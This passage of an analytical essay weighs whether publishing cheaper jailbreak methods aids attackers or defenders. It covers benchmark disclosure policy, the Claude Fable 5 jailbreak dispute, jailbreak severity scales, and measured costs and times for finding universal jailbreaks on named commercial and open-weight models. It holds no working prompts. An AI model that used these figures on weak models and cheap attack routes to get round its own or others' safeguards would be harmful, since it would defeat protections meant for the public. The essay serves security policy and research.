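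The measurements are still rough. When MLCommons checked its automated judge against human labels, the judge passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. It must raise fewer false alarms across the whole benchmark than on the labelled sample, because a 37.9% false-alarm rate would push the overall share of answers judged unsafe far above 18.65%. Three of the five larger models also appeared safer under attack than without it, and MLCommons can't yet say whether they resisted the jailbreaks, failed to understand them, or gave answers that the judge misclassified.

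MLCommons decides separately what to release about the attacks, the results and the scoring.

| | Public | Withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | Broad categories and how MLCommons classifies them | The particular attacks used, the finished prompts and the code |
| Results | Each model's overall grade and gap, plus pooled results by harm and by attack category | Each model's results by harm or attack category |
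| Scoring | The rubric, the rules and the judge's error rates | The AI models that act as judge, with their prompts and settings |

Fear of misuse is only one reason for withholding material. Another is that developers could train their models to pass a known test without making them safer in general, which would ruin the benchmark. MLCommons won't publish each model's results for individual types of harm until it can attach a reliable margin of error. Even then, it expects to keep results on weapons capable of mass harm pooled across models. Safety experts advised that each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that respond to such abuse, so MLCommons plans to release those later.

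Developers got 14 days' notice of publication and could prevent it only if their licence prohibited benchmarking, which no developer's licence did. For version 0.5, in 2025, MLCommons had withheld both the models' names and the attacks. It now discloses more about which models are weak but still withholds the attacks.

MLCommons could build the benchmark only because other people had published attacks, which supports part of the defenders' case. But the benchmark undercuts another part by showing that testers can get much of the benefit of an attack without making working code public. MLCommons reserves access to the attack code for authorised auditors, and one member organisation has already reviewed it under that arrangement. However, researchers without that access can't rerun the test.

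### Who judges the benefit

Attack researchers usually decide for themselves whether the benefits of their work justify releasing it. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed how researchers explain that decision in a neighbouring field, the use of language models for hacking. It covered 16 papers on 15 prototypes. All 16 described penetration tests, in which an organisation pays people to try to break into its systems, as valuable but expensive.

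Authors discussed ethics for 13 of the 15 prototypes and released code or other materials for ten. The most common reason for publishing, given in 60% of cases, was that defenders need to prepare for attackers who use the same technology. In 20% of cases, the authors said their prototype was not yet good enough for real attacks. Three other arguments appeared in two papers each: that similar tools already existed, that attackers were already using language models, and that publication gave defenders and decision-makers useful transparency. Only three papers gave concrete advice on detecting such attacks or suggested repairs.

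The reasons did not always fit the results. One team reported that its system fully succeeded in five of ten simulated networks and partly succeeded in nine, but argued in its ethics section that the system's few capabilities limited the harm it could do. Happe and Cito favour releasing general tools while reporting specific flaws privately, and three of the papers in their sample were their own.

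The main difficulty for the view that efficient attacks are tools for defenders is that authors have an interest in publishing, and their statement that a tool could help defenders isn't evidence that it does. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando complains that jailbreak research has become a contest for better scores instead of improving the understanding of security. The post also relays the concern that researchers are biased towards thinking their own paper is the one worth writing, so reviewers should help judge its impact.

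Authors can reply that critics rarely measure the harm either. Much of the benefit also comes after publication and depends on what other people do, including whether developers act on what they are told. An academic group can't be expected to show in advance that a company will fix its model.

That reply excuses authors from proving the whole benefit, but they still need to measure some of it. They could protect one copy of a small open-weight model with the old method and another with the faster one, spending the same amount of computing on each. If the second copy resists a separate set of attacks better, they have shown that the improvement has some value for defence. If it doesn't, they could still show that the saving lets a tester cover more models or more kinds of harm for the same money.

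## The case for grading each release by severity

The previous two views each give a single answer for all efficiency improvements. The third view is that these releases vary too much for a single answer, and that each should be graded by what it does for attackers. A tenfold speed-up could matter a great deal if it gives people a dangerous ability they had no other way to get, but hardly at all if a free program already does the same job. People who take this view would apply the same test to new kinds of jailbreak, so they would not need to ask whether a release is only an efficiency improvement.

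### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 created demand for a shared severity scale. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Anthropic did not immediately repair the flaw or shut off access, and on June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the model. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew Fable 5 for everyone, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber.

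Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said that it was potentially narrow, not universal, and that the only evidence was verbal. The administration said that a highly credible partner had reported it. Both could have been true, because Anthropic's claim was about what the jailbreak could do and the administration's was about who had found it.

Some security specialists thought the finding hardly counted as a jailbreak. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reported that the security expert Katie Moussouris had confirmed that it amounted to asking the model to fix code. Anthropic called it a borderline case of routine defensive work. Resilient Cyber notes that weaker models, including the small Haiku 4.5, reproduced the demonstration in Anthropic's tests.

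The simplicity of the request is poor evidence that the jailbreak was harmless. A jailbreak that works with an ordinary request is more serious, because anyone can repeat it. The comparison with weaker models is much better evidence.

Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, a figure the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) verified. On June 30 Anthropic announced Fable 5's return and proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Such a scale could have focused the argument between Anthropic and the government on whether weaker models gave the same help, which either side could test, though the two might still have disagreed.

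Evidence beyond this dispute also supports using a scale. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. In June, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If someone can always jailbreak a model, a government can do little with the news that someone has.

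### Anthropic's draft scale

Within days, Anthropic published a fuller draft called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
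| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far one success takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have | Help that widely available tools or weaker AI models also give | Expert-level outputs, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
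| Ease of weaponization | How much human effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | A technique that is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

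Capability gain is scored against the tools an attacker already has, which include vulnerability scanners, public collections of exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) and fuzzers, which feed a system many varied inputs to find the ones that make it fail. The score also depends on the quality of the model's output. If a jailbroken model reports 20 vulnerabilities and only two are real, the score falls, because picking out the real ones takes the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

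Ease of weaponization measures only how easily an attacker can use a jailbreak once they have the instructions for it. A prompt that anyone could use but that one trusted researcher has kept secret would therefore score high for ease and zero for discoverability. Publishing it would immediately raise its discoverability score to the maximum.

The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. The final level can be higher but never lower. Anthropic suggests raising the level if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or if it has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a critical flaw in widely used software. Another possible reason is that attackers could combine the jailbreak with other known weaknesses.

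If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the assessor ignores the other axes and assigns CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the jailbreak is.

The arithmetic shows why the scale needs this rule. Suppose that each extra point makes a jailbreak *k* times as serious. Scores of *g*, *b*, *w* and *d* on the four axes then multiply its seriousness by

*k*<sup>*g*+*b*+*w*+*d*</sup> = *k*<sup>*g*</sup> × *k*<sup>*b*</sup> × *k*<sup>*w*</sup> × *k*<sup>*d*</sup>.

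This is an idealisation, since Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit", but adding scores works roughly like multiplying the underlying quantities, as in the earlier formula uplift = *n* × *p* × *H*. A zero anywhere in that formula makes the uplift zero, whereas a zero score on the scale only multiplies seriousness by *k*<sup>0</sup> = 1. Without the special rule, a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could therefore reach a high level just by being broad, easy and famous.

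Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an attack on databases, gets CJS-0 because common tutorials already teach it.

### A moving baseline

On this scale, the jailbreak in Anthropic's Log4Shell example rates higher in December 2021 than today, when it rates CJS-0. The model does essentially the same thing in both cases, and only the attacker's alternatives have changed.

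A release can also become less severe over time. In January, a faster jailbreak for a leading model might unlock a capability that no other model offers. If open-weight models catch up within eight months, that capability would be available elsewhere by September.

Anthropic uses the same reasoning to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. It tries to block the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. It considers the discovery of easier ones low-risk because defenders benefit from finding and fixing them, but its classifiers still block many low-risk requests out of caution.

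Severity can also rise after a release, because an old jailbreak may still work on a newer model, as one did on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the newer model is more capable, the same jailbreak lets an attacker do more. Authors who grade a speed-up only on today's models could therefore grade it too low, and they can't take back the release when a stronger model comes out.

### Three invented releases

Anthropic designed its scale for jailbreaks rather than for papers or tools. One way to apply it to a release is to score the best version of a jailbreak that attackers had before the release, then the best version they have afterwards. In these examples, a public jailbreak already works on many hacking tasks, but running it takes skill. The scores are invented, and for simplicity every axis runs from 0 to 4.

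| Release | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total before | Total after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenfold speed-up, where other tools already give the same outputs | 0 | not scored | not scored | not scored | 0 | 0 |
| Tenfold speed-up, where the outputs are available nowhere else | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Packaged version for novices, where the outputs are available nowhere else | 4 | 3 | 4 (up from 1) | 4 | 12 | 15 |

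If other tools already give the same outputs, the scoring stops at the first axis, even for a thousandfold speed-up.

If the outputs are available nowhere else, the jailbreak is severe, but it was just as severe before the release. The speed-up reduced the computing needed but not the human work. Someone who saw only the final total of 12 would blame the release for the severity of the original attack. The release could still do harm without changing the total if the cost of computing had kept anyone from using the attack.

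The packaged version raises the total by three points, a large increase on a scale of this kind. However, the package makes up only for a lack of skill in using language models, not a lack of hacking skill. If users still need to be competent hackers to use the outputs, capability gain should be lower than 4, and novices will benefit less from the package than its score for ease suggests.

Without the before-and-after comparison, the grade depends heavily on whether the older version of a jailbreak counts as one of the attacker's existing tools, rather than on what the release changed. Anthropic's baseline includes publicly deployed resources comparable to scanners and exploit frameworks, which might or might not cover a public jailbreak. If it does, a faster version with the same outputs always gets CJS-0, even if it cuts the price of an attack from $10 million to $1,000. If it doesn't,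 a faster version gets the original's full severity grade, even if it saves an attacker only ten cents.

### Savings that the scale can miss

The speed-up in the second example leaves the score unchanged because ease of weaponization measures human effort. Savings in money and computing count only if they also save somebody work. Suppose a search for a working jailbreak runs unattended overnight, and a release cuts its price from $1,000 to $100. The attacker puts in the same few minutes either way, so the score would not change. Yet in the invented example for the first view, this price cut let 30 more people a year attempt an attack, which added $3 million in expected damage.

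Savings in queries are harder to classify. Under Anthropic's June 30 wording, quoted by Resilient Cyber, a jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low for ease. If a person types each attempt, a method that needs fewer attempts saves effort and should score higher. If a program sends the attempts, the method may save only money. Fewer attempts might also make a ban less likely, but none of the four axes covers detection.

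An assessor could still raise the final level because the scores underestimate the real risk. But efficiency research will regularly produce cases like this, and assessors will treat them inconsistently if they have only their own discretion to rely on. In Mitchell's summary of the draft, which is broader than the axis itself, a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires. Adding money and computing to the ease axis would make the scoring match that summary, and assessors could use price estimates like those in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

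A rival scheme from CNAS, meant for the US government, might account for such savings better. It also has four axes but defines them differently.

| Question | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How dangerous is the help, compared with what is already available? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth, within hacking | Universality, within and across domains |
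| Does it work in one exchange, a long conversation or a long autonomous task? | none | Depth |
| How many people can get hold of it and use it? | Ease of weaponization and discoverability | Diffusion |

Diffusion depends on how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak. If a lower price lets more people reproduce it, diffusion rises, regardless of what had stopped them before. The diffusion axis also distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a prompt, which matters a lot for research releases.

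Depth can matter for speed-ups as well. According to Anthropic's documentation, which CNAS cites, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours but took days to extend it to longer autonomous tasks. A release that speeds up only the first few hours of work would save an attacker much less time overall than its headline figure suggests. However, CNAS gives no formula for combining its four axes, so two assessors could agree on every axis and still disagree about overall severity.

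### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system. Like Anthropic's, it resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Forum's system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria correspond to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft.

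The proposal gives the idea wider backing. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That list does not include xAI, whose Grok 4.5 did badly in FAR.AI's tests.

A common scale also needs a common baseline, which the companies did not have in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) left the choice of baseline open and suggested that companies might benefit from harmonising their practices. Without a common baseline, the same jailbreak could be rated critical at one company and informational at another.

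### Who assigns the grade

A developer that grades a jailbreak of its own model has an interest in a low score. Gleave, who leads the non-profit FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to FAR.AI but contest the severity of its findings and decide themselves when to update their safeguards. People who report jailbreaks may have the opposite interest. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets a minimum test score that reports must reach to qualify for 0DIN's reward programme, so researchers who submit reports there want a high score.

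Anthropic's rule that nobody may lower a calculated level gives some protection against self-interest, but the developer still chooses the scores that go into the calculation, where protection matters most. On the invented 0-to-4 axes, a jailbreak that is as broad, easy and public as possible gets a total of 13 out of 16 if its capability gain is 1, but 0 if it has no capability gain. A developer therefore has a strong reason to argue that a small gain is no gain at all, which is close to what Anthropic argued in June.

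Outside checks would help, and capability gain is easier to check than most claims about risk, because anyone who has the details of a jailbreak can give the same task to weaker models and see what they produce. CAISI verified Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 and could presumably verify a score too.

Proposals differ on who should do the grading. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process that would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models across the industry, assess its severity and authorise public disclosure. Resilient Cyber prefers an independent industry body, such as the software-security organisation OWASP, which is developing a general scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The Resilient Cyber article's author is a founding member of that project. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have US government agencies set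 hazard levels for the models themselves, as they already do for nuclear facilities.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to prefer to keep control. They plan to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### Harms other than hacking

Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks, and its baseline test suits that field because an assessor can run a scanner or another model on the same software and see whether it finds the same flaw. Checking whether a biological protocol would work takes longer.

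The definition of capability gain would also need to change for biology. For hacking, Anthropic gives the top score to help that matches or greatly accelerates experts. Much of the concern in biology is about novices, and the UK AI Security Institute's study of virus protocols found a large gain for non-experts. A biology scale that copied the hacking definition might give such a gain a low score.

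Supporters can reply that the other axes transfer easily and that developers had to start somewhere. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a framework that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Other schemes already extend beyond cyber threats. 0DIN's 0-to-10 score comes with tests for biological-weapons content, and the hazard levels in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

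The gap is already a practical problem for efficiency improvements. A faster way to find jailbreaks often works on any subject, so a low CJS level isn't enough to justify releasing it. Researchers would need to grade it for each kind of harm and should probably base the decision on the most severe grade.

### Four scores in one number

People working in software security have already found that a single score can mislead. CVSS scores a flaw's severity in the abstract. As Resilient Cyber points out, it omits whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers can reach the affected system and how much that system matters to its owner. The article cites research finding that relying on CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing flaws to fix at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair rules with a decision procedure based on more of the circumstances.

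The harm a jailbreak can do also depends on where the model is deployed. The same technique does far less damage against a customer-service chatbot than against a model that can act on a company's live systems without supervision. Researchers who publish a jailbreak can't know all the places where people will deploy the models it works on.

A total also doesn't show which axes produced it. Suppose one jailbreak gives unique expert help with a single flaw, is very easy to use and remains secret, so it scores 4, 0, 4 and 0 on the invented 0-to-4 axes. Another gives slight help on several tasks, takes skill to use and is already public, so it scores 1, 2, 1 and 4. Both total 8, but publishing the secret one would raise its total to 12, while publishing the other again would change nothing. Someone deciding whether to release them needs the separate scores, which an assessor could easily report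 beside the level.

Forecasts of actual use could also help. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that someone will exploit a software flaw within 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that organisations using it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based strategy requires. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would need records of which jailbreaks attackers use, and developers presumably hold most of those records.

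Severity scores don't measure the benefit to defenders. Two speed-ups with the same score could differ greatly in how much testing they make practical, so a reviewer would still have to weigh that benefit against the harm. Grading can reduce how often reviewers have to do this, because a release that gives attackers nothing beyond the baseline needs no offsetting benefit.

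## Whether cost is what stops attackers

Making a jailbreak cheaper adds to what attackers can do only if the old cost was stopping some of them. People who count cheaper attacks as uplift assume that it was, while Anthropic's severity scale mostly leaves out monetary cost. Researchers have recently priced jailbreaks at anywhere from a fraction of a cent on small open-weight models to more than $14,000 on the best-defended commercial ones. Whether a tenfold saving matters can therefore depend on the model.

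### Work factor

In security, a system's work factor is the effort an attacker must spend to break it. A cipher that anyone could break in principle still protects a message if breaking it would take a thousand years. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to jailbreaks in *Risk Under Pressure*. They argue that defenders could protect a model by making attacks more expensive, as well as by making them fail more often, because attackers weigh an attack's cost against its return.

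Their unit of effort is the floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on a computer. The count includes the work of the target model, of any other model the attack uses, and of an AI judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The attacker gets up to ten tries at each harmful request and stops after the first success. For each limit λ on the number of tries, let *R*(λ) be the share of requests on which the attack succeeds and *C*(λ) the average computing it uses per request. Plotting *R* against *C* as λ rises gives a risk-compute curve. The compute to 50% risk is the cost at which the attack first succeeds on half of the requests:

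*C*<sub>50</sub> = min<sub>λ</sub> { *C*(λ) : *R*(λ) ≥ 0.5 }.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of requests with one try, using 5 trillion operations on average. With two tries it succeeds on 35% and uses 9 trillion, and with four it succeeds on 52% and uses 15 trillion. If nobody measured it at three tries, its compute to 50% risk is 15 trillion operations. If an attack never reaches 50% success, the value is infinite.

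Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three published attacks on small open-weight models. Some of the results, in trillions of operations, were:

| Model | Cheapest attack | Middle attack | Costliest attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters, before alignment training | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
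| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters, after all training | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 | 31.3 | never reached 50% |

The largest number in the table is about 500 trillion operations. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, can perform up to about 1,000 trillion a second, so at half that speed it would need about one second. Wei, in *The “Bubble” of Risk*, puts the price of eight hours on an H100 at about $36, so one second costs roughly a tenth of a cent.

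That is a best case. On the slower GPUs that Ehghaghi and colleagues used, the most expensive attack took between three and ten hours for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes each. Even at H100 prices, three minutes would cost 23 cents. A tenfold saving would cut that to about two cents, which is very unlikely to change anyone's decision to commit a crime.

Making an attack more efficient may also be useless if another attack already needs less compute. On the larger Qwen2.5 model, a tenfold efficiency gain would bring the most compute-intensive attack down to about 40 trillion operations, but the least intensive one already needs only 22.8 trillion. An attacker who could choose between them would ignore the improvement. Large speed-ups are easiest to achieve on very wasteful attacks, so even a large reported speed-up may not help attackers.

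These prices are for small models without the filters, monitoring and bans that protect a commercial service. They also vary by type of harm. On a safety-trained version of Qwen3, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the most expensive category, harassment, cost roughly five times as much as the cheapest, cybercrime.

### The price of a commercial model

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, gives prices for paid models. The 1,500 combinations that Timm and colleagues tested drew on 67 known attack components, which can combine in more than 100 million ways. A single experienced red teamer assembled the 500 expert combinations. The 360 harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

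Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the testers worked in rounds. They first tried each combination on eight requests in each domain. If it succeeded on at least half of a domain's requests, they tried it on 24, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of that full set. Automated judges classified the answers as successes or failures. In a check against human labels, the judges marked 2.3% of failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, so the models are probably somewhat easier to jailbreak than the results suggest.

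| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average spending per random find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The red teamer's guidance multiplied the success rate by about 12 on Grok and 26 on Gemini. An attacker with that much experience can already reduce the search more than tenfold without a published improvement. The guidance appears to have exposed the same weak points as random search, since the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order) across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains.

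The $14,000 figure is a lower bound. If more than about three in every 1,000 combinations worked, a search of 1,000 would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. Timm and colleagues used that limit on the success rate to calculate a minimum expected price. The true price could be $15,000 or $15 million, and a universal jailbreak of this kind may not exist.

All of these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they leave out the cost of building it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that the prices measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it. The tests also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which cost more to run but can succeed against models that resist everything on FAR.AI's list.

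### A tenfold saving for three attackers

If a jailbreak costs *P* and an attacker has a budget *B*, a tenfold saving lets that attacker in only when

*P*/10 ≤ *B* < *P*.

The next table applies this to attackers with budgets of $100, $2,000 and $20,000, and treats $14,000 as the true price on the two stronger models.

| Price before and after | $100 budget | $2,000 budget | $20,000 budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
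| Grok 4.5: $58 to $5.80 | could already pay | could already pay | could already pay |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro: $278 to $27.80 | can now pay | could already pay | could already pay |
| Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol: $14,000 to $1,400 | still can't pay | can now pay | could already pay |

The saving changes who can afford to attack in two of nine combinations of price and budget. But it leaves the richest attacker with $12,600 more, which could pay for more attempts or for the rest of the crime.

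The bottom row is the least certain because $14,000 is a lower bound. If the true price is $50,000, a tenfold saving reduces it to $5,000, which makes the attack affordable for the attacker with $20,000 but not for the one with $2,000. If the true price is $1 million, the saving doesn't make the attack affordable for any of the three. The attacker with $2,000 can afford the reduced price only if the true price is $20,000 or less.

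The top row is also less certain than it looks, because $58 is an average over 63 finds and an attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues also estimated the price of a first universal jailbreak in a given domain, counting near-duplicates as one find and including the tests needed to confirm that it is reliable. Excluding biology, where they found none, the price was $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini. At these prices, the attacker with $100 can't quite afford Grok, and a tenfold saving makes both models affordable. But someone willing to spend $100 on a serious crime can usually find another $106. A person with $2,000 will have much more trouble finding another $12,000, so price is more likely to be a barrier on the stronger models.

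Attackers can also save money without reading any research. Timm and colleagues estimated that an attacker who tests every candidate in full would pay $3,300 for a first chemistry jailbreak on Gemini. Their main estimate is $307, which assumes the attacker drops poor candidates early.

The calculation so far treats each model separately, but attackers can choose among them. If several models can give the same harmful help, an attacker only has to pay the lowest price. An attacker with $100 who can get what they want from Grok gains nothing when Gemini becomes cheaper, and a saving on Fable 5 matters only for help that Grok and Gemini can't give. Attackers also don't have to accept a less capable model to get weak safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found almost no relationship between models' general ability and their resistance to attack, with ability accounting for about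 10% of the variation.

In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models, and the estimated minimum price was $14,000 on each. An attacker who wants a leading model's help with a biological weapon can't avoid that price by switching to Grok, at least with these methods, so a large saving could do more damage in biology than in the other domains.

New models also change the cost of an attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try had an independent chance of success, an attacker would need an average of about 12 tries against Astra, compared with 2.4 against Sol. That is almost five times as many, so an attacker whose cost per try had fallen tenfold would still spend about half as much as before.

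### Hours of expert work

UK AISI measures jailbreaks by the time its own specialists need, which reflects skill and persistence better than a price does. These times vary widely, though less than FAR.AI's prices. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies described a model that took the team about five hours to break for biological requests but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took from half an hour to five hours.

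The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the universal jailbreak the team built for GPT-5.5 in six hours worked on every malicious hacking request in OpenAI's set, including long, multi-step tasks. Penligent, a security company, reports from OpenAI's documentation that UK AISI also found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours.

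FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5 either. At $200 an hour, an invented but plausible wage, six hours of an expert's time would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of the $14,000 minimum that FAR.AI estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol. So the $14,000 applies to someone who runs a standard toolkit, and a very good red teamer may be able to find a universal jailbreak for much less.

An ordinary criminal couldn't expect to match UK AISI's times. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute's team unreleased prototypes and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors, and switched off some protections and enforcement. The times also exclude work done by software. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using a custom program to send a model thousands of automated prompts. An outsider who did that would risk losing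 their account.

Who searches for a jailbreak seems to matter more than how long they search. Value The Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model* reports that outsiders in an Anthropic reward programme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for jailbreaks before Fable 5 launched and found no universal one. UK AISI's specialists had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. The comparison is loose because the two groups may have had different access and standards, but the difference is very large.

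A release that cuts an expert's search from six hours to 36 minutes probably adds few attackers, because anyone with that skill and a serious purpose could have set aside six hours. It would add many more if it let a novice do what previously required an expert.

### What an attacker could use instead

Even a price high enough to keep attackers from using a model does little to stop them if they can get the same help elsewhere. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) found that web searches and open-weight models without safeguards were enough to complete most of the tasks in existing misuse tests. A jailbreak's success on those tests therefore shows that it can defeat a safeguard, but not that it gives attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere.

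Brown and colleagues measure the difference directly. For a set of tasks *T*,

Δ(*T*) = *r*<sub>attack</sub>(*T*) − *r*<sub>weak</sub>(*T*),

where *r*<sub>attack</sub> is the share of tasks that an attacker completes correctly by attacking a strong, safeguarded model, and *r*<sub>weak</sub> is the share that a weak model without safeguards completes when simply asked. If the attack completes 90% of the tasks and the weak model 85%, the uplift is five percentage points, however impressive the 90% looks by itself.

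To find tasks with more room for uplift, the researchers had a strong model write 4,800 candidate questions. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained model refused to give it, and two weaker open-weight models usually got it wrong. About 1% met these criteria, including 50 on biology. The weaker models did little better than guessing on those 50, while GPT-5 answered correctly 1.3% of the time when asked directly and 50.6% of the time under the most successful attack.

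Jailbreaking a strong model can therefore give real uplift. But the selection favoured questions that weak models fail, so the result shows only that such questions exist, not how often attackers need them answered. The weak models also date from 2024, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since. As *r*<sub>weak</sub> rises, the uplift on the same questions shrinks.

UK AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it also trailed the leading American closed models.

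Attackers can improve an open-weight model too. Wei reports that the $36 of computing mentioned above raised an AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40%. An attacker with $100 may do better to spend it this way than on jailbreaking a commercial service, because nobody can ban them from their own copy of the model.

Open-weight models are not an adequate substitute for a jailbroken model when an attacker needs the newest abilities. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a hacking request, they pass it to the older Opus 4.8, so the safeguarded model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the version without these safeguards, scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing exploits. A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers gives an attacker this extra ability, which may not be available in any open-weight model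 for some months.

The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the appearance of a new AI ability and the point when attackers can use it cheaply. Defenders can use the ability during that time. A cheaper jailbreak for the strongest models shortens the buffer. If open-weight models catch up after six months and the jailbreak is released after four, it shortens the buffer by at most two months.

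### Saving a jailbreak for later

An attacker who can afford a jailbreak may still choose not to use it yet. Using one makes it easier for the developer to notice and repair, and the next model may be more useful to attack. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* sets out a simple model of this choice. Suppose the chance that a jailbreak still works halves every *h* months, while the value of a successful attack grows by its original amount every τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months, relative to attacking now, is

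*U*(Δ) = 2<sup>−Δ/*h*</sup> × (1 + Δ/τ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

Δ* = *h*/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative.

The essay estimates τ at about 4.3 months, based on how fast the length of tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling. With that value, a jailbreak with a half-life of a year is worth holding for 13 months, which nearly doubles its expected value. If the half-life is below three months, the attacker does best to use it at once.

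This makes a lack of attacks weaker evidence that a model is safe. Few people may attack a model because attacks cost too much, or because the most capable attackers are waiting for a better model. The essay also suggests that some people with the right skills haven't started jailbreaking because current models aren't yet useful enough to them. A tenfold saving would make little difference to the attackers who are waiting or to the skilled people who haven't started, since neither group is short of money.

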